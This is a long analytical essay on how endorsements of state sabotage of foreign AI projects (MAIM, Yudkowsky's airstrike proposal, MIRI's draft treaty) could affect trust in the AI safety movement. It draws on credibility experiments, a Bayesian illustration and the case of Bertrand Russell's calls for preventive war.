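# Costs to the AI safety movement of endorsing state sabotage of rival AI projects

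## What counts as endorsing state sabotage, and who has done it?

The AI safety movement consists of researchers, organisations, funders and campaigners who work mainly to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. It has no common leadership or platform. Some members do technical research on keeping AI systems under human control, others press governments to regulate AI or halt its development, and some work on international security. Much of their worry is about superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

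State sabotage is a government's deliberate disruption of another country's AI project by covert interference, open cyber attack or physical force, including kinetic attacks, which use physical weapons. A few prominent people in the AI safety movement have said that governments should threaten such sabotage, or carry it out, when a foreign project becomes too dangerous. Saying so may lose them the trust of several groups, including the general public and AI scientists in the countries that would be targets. It may also lose them the trust of civil libertarians, who defend privacy, free expression, due process and limits on state power, and of the AI ethics community, researchers and advocates concerned mainly with present harms of AI such as discrimination, surveillance, labour abuse and concentrated corporate power. How much trust they risk depends partly on what they have endorsed, and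 their positions differ considerably.

### Why some safety advocates favour sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarizes the argument: a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to undermine its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger every country, including itself. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and the threat of stopping it may be enough.

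People who want force available differ in how they weigh the danger of losing control of AI against the danger of one state monopolizing it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley founded in 2000, worries above all about loss of control. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short account of its draft treaty, starts from the claim that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. If that is right, a state would gain little from a monopoly on superintelligence because it would not control what it had built. Hendrycks and colleagues also see grave danger in a monopoly that its owner does control. This difference affects what each side would use force to prevent. MIRI wants to stop any attempt at superintelligence by anyone, while the MAIM argument concerns one state's hurried bid to get there alone.

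In both versions the force would be preventive, meaning it would be used against a danger expected later rather than an attack under way or about to begin.

People who take this reasoning seriously commit to it to different degrees. Some predict that states will sabotage one another's AI projects, some study what would follow if they did, and some publicly support sabotage or the threat of it. Only this third group counts as endorsing sabotage. Their support takes three forms, ordered here from broad international authority for the force to none: using force to enforce a treaty, threatening force to deter a rival, and one state acting alone on its own judgment. This order does not track the amount of force, and the treaty proposals are the most explicit about airstrikes.

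### Predicting and studying sabotage

The best source for a numerical prediction is *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* by Oscar Delaney, an associate researcher at the think tank IAPS. Delaney breaks the MAIM argument into three premises. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China does the sabotaging, but he notes that the roles could be reversed.

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. Delaney gives this about 70%.
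2. If so, China will take action that delays American AI development by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
3. If both hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Again he gives about 60%.

Multiplying Delaney's three probabilities (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the fear of it, will delay AI development by six months or more. This figure is one analyst's judgment, and the premises depend on each other more than the multiplication suggests. For example, Delaney notes that China is less likely to act if it expects a fierce American response. He lists actions China might take, up to assassinating researchers and using nuclear weapons, but he does not recommend them.

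Delaney calls this forecast descriptive MAIM. Normative MAIM is the view that the safest likely path to superintelligence is for the United States and China to raise their capabilities slowly and together, under a continuing threat of sabotage, and that people who want a good outcome should help bring this about. A person can accept the forecast and reject the recommendation, and Delaney draws opposite advice from the same premises to show how. Anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should want data centres in remote places and should not want the tightest possible cyber security, while anyone who prefers the race should want hardened data centres and a credible American promise of severe retaliation. He says the choice depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to learn to control superintelligence in the time available, and how much worse or better a future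 shared with China would be than one under American dominance. He does not settle the matter, but he says that *Superintelligence Strategy* defended both readings and that some of the responses to it confused them.

Barnett and Scher (2025), of MIRI's Technical Governance Team, study sabotage in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* but don't support it as a strategy. Their agenda groups about 400 research questions under four scenarios for how governments might respond to advanced AI. In one, called Threat of Sabotage, AI progress stays slow because countries threaten to interfere with each other's projects. They doubt this would be stable, because security at AI companies would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for foreign governments to monitor and disrupt the work, and nobody can count on that lasting. They rate the four scenarios as follows,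 where "lock-in" means a lasting harmful order such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internationally agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation, as today | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

On these ratings the sabotage regime is better than an American race, but the two researchers still judge its risk of catastrophe unacceptable. They want further research mainly to find a way out of it and into an agreement with verification. Some of their research questions are about which methods states might use against each other and how well these would work. A foreign laboratory that read those questions might see little difference between studying sabotage and preparing for it.

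### Force as the enforcement of a treaty

The best-known endorsement came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, in a 2023 TIME magazine article. He wrote the article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in response to an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted to shut down every large cluster of GPUs (the chips used to train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap over time.

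The article became famous for its passage on countries outside the agreement. If intelligence shows that such a country is building a GPU cluster, Yudkowsky wrote, governments should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium, and should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He added that diplomats should put preventing AI extinction scenarios above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that allied nuclear powers should accept some risk of such an exchange to reduce the risk of large training runs.

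So he proposed a standing policy for governments, with open military force as the last resort. He did not call for any particular strike or want an advantage for the United States, and he wrote that China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking one. But the data centre in his example belongs to a country that has not signed any agreement. On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site that many people in the movement use, readers of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* argued over whether attacking such a country would count as treaty enforcement. One commenter said it would not. Another compared it with the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that a country that refused to join and then flagrantly made such weapons could also expect retaliation, possibly military. That comparison explains why signatories might feel entitled to act, but the country they would bomb still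 has not consented to the treaty.

MIRI has since written the idea into a draft treaty between the United States and China, which other countries would later join. Its Technical Governance Team published the draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, in November 2025. A version of the enforcement clause, *Article XII*, is on the website for the book that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published that year. It allows a member state to take "Protective Actions" against any state or other actor, member or not, on credible evidence that the target is developing superintelligence or is about to start. These actions may include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips, and military attacks on AI hardware.

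The draft limits this power. Except in emergencies, states must first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The action must be necessary and proportionate, must keep harm to civilians low "wherever practical", and may not serve as a pretext for regime change or seizing territory. The acting state must publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping. Other members promise not to treat a measured action as aggression and not to retaliate.

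Two features of the text weaken these limits. First, *Article XII* is based on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter and refers to "pre-emptive" action, but a state could use it against a development programme long before any system capable of harm existed. Such action would be preventive in the sense given above. Second, a single state can decide to act, and an Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. According to MIRI, the Council would at first consist of the United States and China and would govern by unanimous consent. On a plain reading, it could not find either country at fault without that country's agreement.

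*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by MIRI's team, explicitly provides for the use of force, which similar agreements leave unsaid. In the notes, the team calls deterrence core to the agreement's effectiveness, and argues that clear incentives work better than hints and that an explicit clause can include safeguards against abuse. It treats narrowly targeted airstrikes as a last resort after diplomacy has failed, to restrain leaders who wrongly believe that superintelligence would benefit them. David Abecassis, writing for the same team, describes the signatories as a defensive military coalition. The mechanics are close to MAIM's, except that a common rule also binds the enforcers.

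The draft treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps used in training). MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had already trained about 30 models with more than ten times that amount. Member states must move every cluster of more than 16 high-end chips into monitored facilities, and a well-funded university laboratory owns roughly that many. Countries outside the treaty face stricter limits under *Article I*, which denies them any chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Exceeding the training limit would not by itself permit an attack, because the enforcement clause also requires evidence of work aimed at superintelligence.

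In May 2026 MIRI restated the position with the same emphasis. The summary presents the treaty as a way to avoid war, since it argues that states that grasp the danger may attack if they have no alternative. It still acknowledges a right to "narrow, targeted cyber and military operations" if everything else fails.

### The threat as deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which in 2023 organised a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. They argue that governments should view AI as a national security issue, and they openly promote what scholars of international relations call securitization, the process by which people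 come to treat an issue as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

Hendrycks and colleagues start their deterrence argument from the dilemma described earlier. They argue that large data centres are hard to hide and defend, so sabotaging them costs little compared with protecting them, though whether sabotage would work is disputed. They conclude that a government tempted to race for a monopoly must expect rivals to disable its project before completion, and will not try if it understands this. They call MAIM the default regime, meaning that it follows from the great powers' situation without any treaty. They liken it to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one.

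"Superintelligence Strategy" ranks hostile acts by severity on an escalation ladder: espionage, covert sabotage, overt cyber attacks, kinetic attacks, and broader hostilities. It says kinetic attacks are probably unnecessary. It recommends that each power make its ladder known in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. It also calls for data centres far from cities, inspections, and a clear distinction between projects that threaten the balance and ordinary commercial AI services.

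They also call for more cyberweapons, writing that states "could improve their ability to maim destabilizing AI projects with cyberattacks" so that they don't have to bomb them. They repeat in the conclusion that states can expand this arsenal. In an appendix, they suggest measuring progress on deterrence by the number of undisclosed software flaws that could disable a major AI project.

However, Hendrycks and colleagues do not propose American supremacy. They reject a US congressional commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, which they expect would end in extreme escalation. They argue that satellites would easily spot the compound, that many of the researchers it needed would be Chinese nationals, and that China would respond rather than wait for the result. They also reject a voluntary moratorium, because militaries want the very capabilities it would forbid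 and states will break treaties that are not backed by the threat of force. They intend the standoff to be temporary. Once tensions ease, they hope states will develop superintelligence slowly, under multilateral supervision and with an agreed sharing of the benefits.

The paper denies that this amounts to endorsement. Its list of frequently asked questions includes whether it advocates attacks on other countries' AI facilities, and the answer is "No". The paper says it describes a dynamic that may soon exist, much as analysts of mutual assured destruction described one without wanting nuclear war. The denial holds for attacks but not for the threat of them, because the paper also recommends steps that would make the threat more credible, including better means of carrying it out. A deterrence threat is a declared readiness to do harm if a rival takes a named step, and people who urge states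 to acquire and signal that readiness are supporting the threat.

The Cold War comparison also fits less well than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate for a nuclear attack, whereas a state that carries out its threat under MAIM strikes first, in response to a research project. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "preventive sabotage" in the abstract and a "retaliatory response" in the conclusion, and the first term is more accurate.

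Their allies in Washington have been less careful. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper* quotes the fund's executive director, Varun Krovi, who said that the paper "is not a theoretical exercise; it's a call to action". He told policymakers that they must implement the strategy, citing American leadership as one reason. This explicitly supports normative MAIM, and the goal of American leadership fits poorly with the paper's case against a monopoly.

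### One state acting alone

The strongest endorsement would be to urge a particular government to sabotage its rivals unilaterally, with no treaty or mutual restraint. Bertrand Russell took a similar position on nuclear weapons when he proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union, as Hendrycks and colleagues recall.

In this literature, the position on AI closest to endorsing state sabotage is the call for an American race. Barnett and Scher base their "US National Project" scenario on writings by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In it, the American government races to develop advanced AI and then establishes unilateral control over AI development worldwide. According to *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), the racing view gives priority to not slowing one's own country down and to trying to slow its competitors.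 A government can try to slow competitors with export controls alone, so calling for a race doesn't amount to calling for sabotage, but it does provide a motive for sabotage that is unrelated to safety.

*Superintelligence Strategy* distinguishes its proposal from a "pivotal act", in which someone, possibly not a state, would use advanced AI to stop everyone else from building dangerous systems. A private pivotal act would not count as state sabotage, though a hostile reader may not make the distinction.

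### Disagreement inside the movement

The people who endorse force disagree about the form it should take. Barnett and Scher object to rivals policing one another through threats of sabotage without common rules, but their own team's treaty authorises sabotage as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors dismiss moratoriums as toothless, and MIRI later tried to meet that criticism by including both inspections and force in its draft. Delaney also draws on critical responses to MAIM from people at RAND, IAPS and MIRI.

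Opposing an AI race also does not show whether someone endorses state sabotage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, defining such risks as events that could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm. They instead propose international cooperation, "and perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures", but do not specify those measures.

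Some commenters in the forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* flatly rejected airstrikes on data centres. One, who said they were frightened of advanced AI, called bombing Chinese data centres suicidal and later added that bombing those of weaker countries was probably wrong too. A defender replied to critics that Yudkowsky had merely been frank about what it means to treat AI like nuclear proliferation. Much of the disagreement was about how likely catastrophe is. One participant described Yudkowsky as believing it is more than 99% likely on the present course, in which case a higher risk of nuclear war can look worth accepting. The same participant put the likelihood below 20% and found the plan "absolutely insane". Because the commenters were self-selected, the thread cannot show how many people in the movement hold each view, but it does show that people can believe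 in the danger without supporting the airstrikes.

The commenters also disagreed about how the article would affect everyone else who worries about AI. One expected the movement to lose credibility with people who had been sympathetic to safety research. Another thought that extreme talk draws attention to a cause and can raise support for its moderates. Researchers who study social movements use the term "radical flank effect" for any increase or decrease in support for a movement's moderates caused by its more extreme members or tactics.

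## How does one endorsement change what outsiders think of the whole movement?

The forum commenters who argued over Yudkowsky's article were guessing at how outsiders would react to it. One person's endorsement reduces outsiders' trust in the whole movement only if they attribute the statement to the movement as well as to the speaker, and then revise their view of what the movement wants. An outsider may instead decide that the speaker represents nobody else, or may accept that the movement favours sabotage and still think well of its motives.

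### How a few speakers come to stand for a movement

People who do not follow AI policy closely probably know the AI safety movement through a few people, such as Yudkowsky and Hendrycks. Those who remember the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which Hendrycks's organisation arranged, may assume that its signatories also support MAIM. Signing the statement did not commit them to that, but nobody can say so on behalf of the whole movement.

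Outsiders can attribute members' views to a whole organisation even when it has a leadership and has taken no position. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and critic of partisanship in science, recalls asking Frank Press, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, why the Academy had never studied the missile defence system President Reagan proposed in the 1980s. Press answered that about 60% of the Academy's members had signed a petition against the system. He believed politicians would therefore dismiss any Academy report on it, even one by a balanced committee. This is one official's recollection of a reaction he expected, and nobody tested whether he was right. Most of the Academy's members had also signed the petition, whereas only a few people in the AI safety movement have endorsed sabotage, though outsiders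 can't easily find out how many.

People who want a treaty, people who want deterrence and people who only do technical research all write about superintelligence and loss of control, which makes them harder for outsiders to tell apart. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, point out that laypeople draw vague boundaries around categories in general, and suggest that a radical group might therefore affect opinion of neighbouring movements as well as its own.

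Some outsiders also look at who pays for research, and two security think tanks have disclosed links between their reports and philanthropists who fund AI safety. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND, a public policy and national security research organisation, covers exercises in which participants played senior American officials during a cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents. RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts. The donors it names include Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker whose causes include AI safety, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who also funds AI safety work. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, likewise thanks Open Philanthropy for the support that made possible *Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), a study of whether AI will help cyber attackers more than defenders.

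RAND writes that its donors do not influence its findings or recommendations, and CNAS claims sole editorial control. Withers mostly recommends defensive measures, such as better cyber security and more research on cyber defence. Neither document shows a funder paying for an endorsement of sabotage, and people at RAND were among the critics of MAIM. The acknowledgements show only that some of the money behind AI safety also reaches institutions that advise the American national security establishment. A suspicious reader could take that as evidence of a common purpose.

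### What an endorsement suggests about motives

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much the second step can matter. The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from any survey. Suppose an observer gives a 20% probability to the idea that safety is a front for national advantage, and 80% to the idea that the movement is sincere. The observer thinks a front would endorse sabotage of foreign AI projects with a probability of 60%, and a sincere group with a probability of 10%. Then an endorsement appears, and the observer attributes it to the movement. The new probability of a front is:

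(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%

Although a sincere group could have made the same statement, the observer's suspicion has tripled because they think a front is six times as likely to make it.

Suppose the speaker also says that other countries would be entitled to stop his or her own state's projects under the same rule. A front for national advantage has little reason to say this, so the observer puts the likelihood of such a statement at 10% from a front and 8% from a sincere group. The probability that the group is a front is then 0.02 / 0.084, or about 24%, which is only slightly above the observer's initial estimate.

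Observers who start with different suspicions end up in different places, even if they agree on all the likelihoods:

| Belief in a front beforehand | After an endorsement aimed only at rivals | After an endorsement that also covers the speaker's own state |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 6% |
| 20% | 60% | 24% |
| 50% | 86% | 56% |

The same calculation can account for doubt about whether the speaker represents the movement. Suppose the observer who began at 20% thinks there is only a 25% chance that the speaker does. Suppose also that the observer thinks a lone speaker would have a 10% chance of endorsing sabotage, whatever the movement's motives. The endorsement is then 22.5% likely if the movement is a front (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1) and still 10% likely if it is sincere. The observer's belief that the movement is a front rises to 36% instead of 60%. A movement can therefore avoid much of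 the damage, but not all of it, if it can persuade people that the speaker represents only themselves.

The endorsements described earlier fall between the one-sided and even-handed cases. MIRI's draft treaty permits action against members as well as outsiders, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to disable an American bid for monopoly. Krovi's call to implement their strategy, partly for the sake of American leadership, is much closer to what the observer would expect from a front. Even-handed language may also do little to reassure the observer if they think only one country could carry out the sabotage. A front also has a reason to use such language once people know that it earns trust.

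The example leaves out a third possibility, that the movement is both sincere and dangerous. If a treaty might allow foreign aircraft to bomb the data centre where a scientist works, that scientist may fully believe that the treaty's drafters want to prevent extinction and still refuse to work with them.

People seem to judge experts partly by the motives they infer. In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) asked 2,453 American adults to read a newspaper article by a fictional scientist, Dr. Wilson, about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. In some versions he only described the danger. In others he also proposed a law that was either mild, such as signs about hand washing, or controversial, such as compulsory annual flu shots. The team later found errors in its data and published new coefficients in *Correction* (2019), where it says its interpretation is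 unchanged.

According to the corrected figures, proposing compulsory flu shots lowered Dr. Wilson's credibility by 0.38 points on an eight-point scale, compared with only describing the danger. Readers were also less likely to think he wanted to inform or serve the public, and more likely to think his political views had motivated him. Once the researchers accounted for the other motives, the perceived political motive had almost no relation to his credibility. Readers' doubts about whether he wanted to serve the public explained more of the loss. A controversial proposal on severe weather raised his credibility by 0.26 points, though, and those on marijuana and climate change made no significant difference.

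Beall and colleagues also cite a well-established finding from persuasion research that people trust speakers less if they seem to serve their own interests and can trust them more if they argue against those interests. This supports the distinction in the Bayesian example between sparing one's own country and including it. It also suggests that anyone who endorses sabotage may have trouble earning trust in the target country, where listeners may not feel part of the public the speaker wants to serve.

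### What happens to trust when experts take sides

Experts can often argue for a policy without losing much trust. In a 2014 experiment, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University had 1,235 Americans read a biography of a fictional climate scientist and one of his Facebook posts. Some versions of the post only discussed evidence. Others called for action in general, for lower emissions from coal-fired power plants, or for more nuclear power plants. Only the call for nuclear power noticeably reduced his credibility, and trust in climate scientists as a group did not noticeably decline in any version. The study was published in 2017, and one of the team describes it in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. The number of participants comes from Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*.

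The test was mild, because participants saw only a short post promoting an interview, not the interview itself, and rated every version as more scientific than political. Simon Donner, a climate scientist who studies how far colleagues can go in advocacy, welcomed the results in a commentary. But *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that he warned scientists not to take them as a licence to say anything without regard to the consequences.

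Taking sides in an election had much larger effects. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and analysed the 3,885 who supported Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Half read a summary of the editorial in which the journal *Nature* endorsed Biden, and the other half read about the journal's new visual design.

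Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in *Nature*'s knowledge by 0.85 standard deviations and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new COVID variants, 37% of Trump supporters in the control group asked for the one from *Nature*. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who had read about the endorsement. Biden supporters' trust in the journal's knowledge rose by only 0.11 standard deviations, and their trust in its impartiality did not change significantly. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

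Zhang also measured whether the loss of trust spread from *Nature* to scientists in general. Trump supporters' trust in American scientists fell by 0.13 standard deviations for knowledge and 0.16 for impartiality, about 15% and 25% of the corresponding losses for *Nature*. This is the closest these experiments come to measuring attribution. Scientists who had made no endorsement were trusted somewhat less because a prominent journal in their field had made one. Zhang cautions that the spread may depend on the journal's fame, since the public may see *Nature* as typical of science as a whole. By the same reasoning, an endorsement by a well-known figure in the AI safety movement would reduce trust in other members more than one by an obscure researcher.

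Before showing participants the message, Zhang also asked how likely they thought it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. This supports the Bayesian account, since people who already expected the endorsement learned less from it. If outsiders react to endorsements of sabotage in the same way, another call for airstrikes from MIRI would harm the movement less than a first call from a group known for caution.

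Zhang explains the contrast with Kotcher and colleagues using Donner's scale, which runs from reporting facts to telling people what political action to take. Urging lower emissions sits lower on this scale than urging people to vote for a particular candidate. Support for state sabotage is hard to place. It recommends a policy, as Dr. Wilson did. Proposing a treaty that binds every country might be like the nuclear power post, an unpopular proposal that harms mainly the person who makes it. But demanding that one's own government sabotage a named rival takes a side, so it is more like the endorsement of Biden.

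Newer experiments broadly agree with Zhang's. *Presidential candidate endorsements by scientific journals decrease trust in science* (Syropoulos et al., 2026) reports three experiments with 6,281 participants in total. According to Pielke's summary, participants read a neutral description of a journal, either alone or with excerpts from its real election editorials of 2020 or 2024. Those who read the excerpts trusted science less as an institution. Trust fell clearly among moderates and conservatives, while the changes among liberals were small and not statistically significant. The result for moderates suggests that endorsements can reduce trust even among people who were not already hostile.

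Activism has smaller effects. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of profiles, one of an activist scientist and one of a non-activist scientist. In the first study, with 491 participants, a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians seemed slightly less competent and more hypocritical than one who gave public lectures and interviews, but was no less persuasive. The team planned its second study using an effect of about 0.15 standard deviations. In that study, with 636 participants, the activist had been arrested for trying to block trains. The activist again seemed less competent and more hypocritical, and participants also lost some trust in other scientists in the same field.

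Thürmer and colleagues also review an earlier experiment on protests against oil and gas drilling, in which scientists who joined the protests were seen as no less credible than scientists who only endorsed them. The experiment did not include scientists who stayed out of the matter, so both groups may have lost credibility, or neither. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that people who call for an action will escape blame by leaving others to carry it out.

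These experiments all measured how Americans reacted to journals or scientists taking part in American politics and protest, and none tested reactions to covert action by a state. Endorsing sabotage could therefore do the movement more or less harm than the experiments suggest. A Trump supporter who reads an endorsement of Biden feels insulted at most, whereas a foreign researcher who reads an endorsement of sabotage may feel physically threatened. But an American reader might approve of threats against a rival country and trust the speaker more. People who support covert sabotage also cannot easily prove that they have no part in it, whereas protesters act in the open. The experiments also measured reactions within minutes of a single message, and Zhang leaves open how long the effects last. They are good evidence that one member's actions can raise or lower trust in the rest of a group,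 but the sizes of their effects should not be applied to AI.

### Can a radical endorsement help the moderates?

Experiments also support the opposite possibility, a positive radical flank effect. Simpson and colleagues ran two experiments in which Americans read about two groups in the same movement. In the animal rights experiment (1,116 participants), the first group either held peaceful demonstrations or, depending on the version, blocked traffic, threw blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks and in some cases advocated violence against farmers and meat producers. In the climate change experiment (1,656 participants), the radical version of the first group damaged company property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group.

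Radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them but slightly increased support for the moderate group. Support for the moderates was 5.25 on a seven-point scale when the other group was radical and 5.01 when it was peaceful. In the climate experiment, the figures were 73 and 69 out of 100. Both gains were about 0.14 standard deviations. Participants supported the moderates more because they saw them as less radical by contrast and so identified with them more. The effect was similar for Republicans and Democrats, and support for the movement's broader aims did not fall.

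On this evidence, a researcher who calls for inspections and limits on training might look more reasonable beside someone who calls for airstrikes. However, Simpson and colleagues varied the radical group's aims separately from its tactics, and its aims had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. They suspect that the public pays more attention to actions than to words. People who endorse state sabotage are only proposing what governments should do, which resembles a radical aim more than a radical tactic, although the radical tactics in the animal rights experiment included advocating violence. The case that such endorsements help moderates is therefore weaker than the radical flank effect alone would suggest.

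An observer can also consider a researcher's own proposals moderate and still suspect that the researcher works for a movement that serves one country. Simpson and colleagues measured how radical the moderates seemed and how much people supported them, but did not ask whether people suspected the moderates of hidden motives.

Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments may also have favoured a positive result. Participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which makes the contrast easy to see. With more time in between, people's impression of the radicals might affect their view of the moderates. The researchers found a sign of this in the climate experiment. After they accounted for how much support participants thought the moderates had from other people, the direct effect of the radical tactics on support for the moderates was negative.

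Simpson and colleagues expect the benefit to grow if moderates openly distance themselves from radicals, and to shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the two are one group. In their experiments, the two groups had separate names and no stated connection. In AI safety, opponents can easily connect moderates with supporters of sabotage because Hendrycks had a part in both the extinction statement and the MAIM proposal.

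## What happened to earlier experts linked to threats or covert operations?

Historical cases can cover decades, whereas experiments on scientists' credibility measure reactions within minutes. However, other events usually explain part of what happened in the historical cases. The closest precedent for endorsing state sabotage is Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, who publicly urged Western governments to threaten the Soviet Union with war. The cases from Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and the American standards body NIST involve secret operations or military strikes, so they are better evidence of what may follow sabotage itself than of what follows a call for it.

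### What Russell proposed

Until 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs. Russell feared that a later war between two nuclear powers would destroy civilization, and he wanted a world government to control the major weapons. In December 1947 he told the Royal Empire Society that a Western alliance could invite the Soviet Union to join on the alliance's terms and threaten war if it refused. He was inclined to think the Soviet Union would give in.

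Hendrycks and colleagues write that Russell "proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union to thwart its rise". But in the source they cite, *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (1994), Perkins reviewed more than a dozen of Russell's public statements from 1945 to 1948 and found no call for an immediate attack. Until 1947 Russell recommended an ultimatum that he expected the Soviets to accept. He became more doubtful in early 1948, after a Communist coup in Czechoslovakia and continued Soviet opposition to the Baruch Plan, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy. In March he still recommended the threat but offered no opinion on whether it would work.

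In May 1948 Russell went further in a private letter to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist. He wrote that Communism "must be wiped out" and that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Perkins considers this the only time Russell recommended a threat he expected to end in war, and calls the position morally offensive.

David Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, denies that Russell publicly advocated preventive war. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he will face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who seeks the death penalty after a guilty verdict wants an execution. On Blitz's account, Russell likewise wanted an agreement, and the threat of war was a way to get it.

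Lackey (1996), in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, thinks such distinctions make no moral difference. He imagines a serial killer who has resolved to murder the next girl he meets in a pink polka-dot dress. The killer is no less wicked for thinking he is unlikely to meet one. Lackey adds that Russell knew very little about how Stalin would react, and that a threat works only if its target believes it. Governments that followed Russell's advice would therefore have had to choose between ineffective bluffs and "murderous commitments".

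Perkins and Blitz describe more accurately what Russell said in public, but Lackey better explains how people in the Soviet Union would probably have heard it, since Russell's confidence that their government would back down gave them little protection if he was wrong. The dispute also applies to MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks, since mutual threats may prevent conflict, which is close to Blitz's defence of Russell. Yet they describe Russell's proposal without mentioning that his threat was conditional, and hostile readers are likely to leave out the conditions in their paper too.

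### How the proposal followed him

Russell made his best-known statement on 20 November 1948, at Westminster School in London. When an audience member asked about Britain's chances of surviving another war, Russell answered that if Soviet aggression continued, the West could fight before the Soviet Union had the bomb, fight afterwards, or submit. *The Observer* ran the headline "Fight Before Russia Finds Atom Bomb", and the Communist *Daily Worker* ran "Earl Russell Calls for Atom War". Russell replied in *The Observer* that he had urged the democracies to be ready to use force, but had not urged immediate war.

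Nobody surveyed opinion of Russell before and after these reports, so the evidence that he lost trust consists of individual reactions. In November 1950 Kingsley Martin, the editor of the *New Statesman*, wrote that Russell had decided it would be good morals and good politics to start bombing Moscow. That same month, after Russell had commented on the Soviet Union during an American lecture tour, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements on preventive war. Only 50 of its 422 members attended, but Russell felt obliged to resign as the club's honorary president. In a 1951 letter to the *New Statesman*, he complained that misreporting had led possible allies, whom he didn't name, "to regard me as an enemy."

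Russell's later explanations made things worse. In his 1951 letter he admitted that he had once hoped threats might get the Soviets to accept the Baruch Plan. Two years later he told *The Nation*, an American magazine, that the story of his support for a preventive atomic war was "a Communist invention". Marseille then published the private letter in 1954, with Russell's permission. When a BBC interviewer asked in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war, Russell said: "It's entirely true, and I don't repent of it." He added that he had expected the Russians to give way. He later claimed that he had forgotten his earlier views when he denied them.

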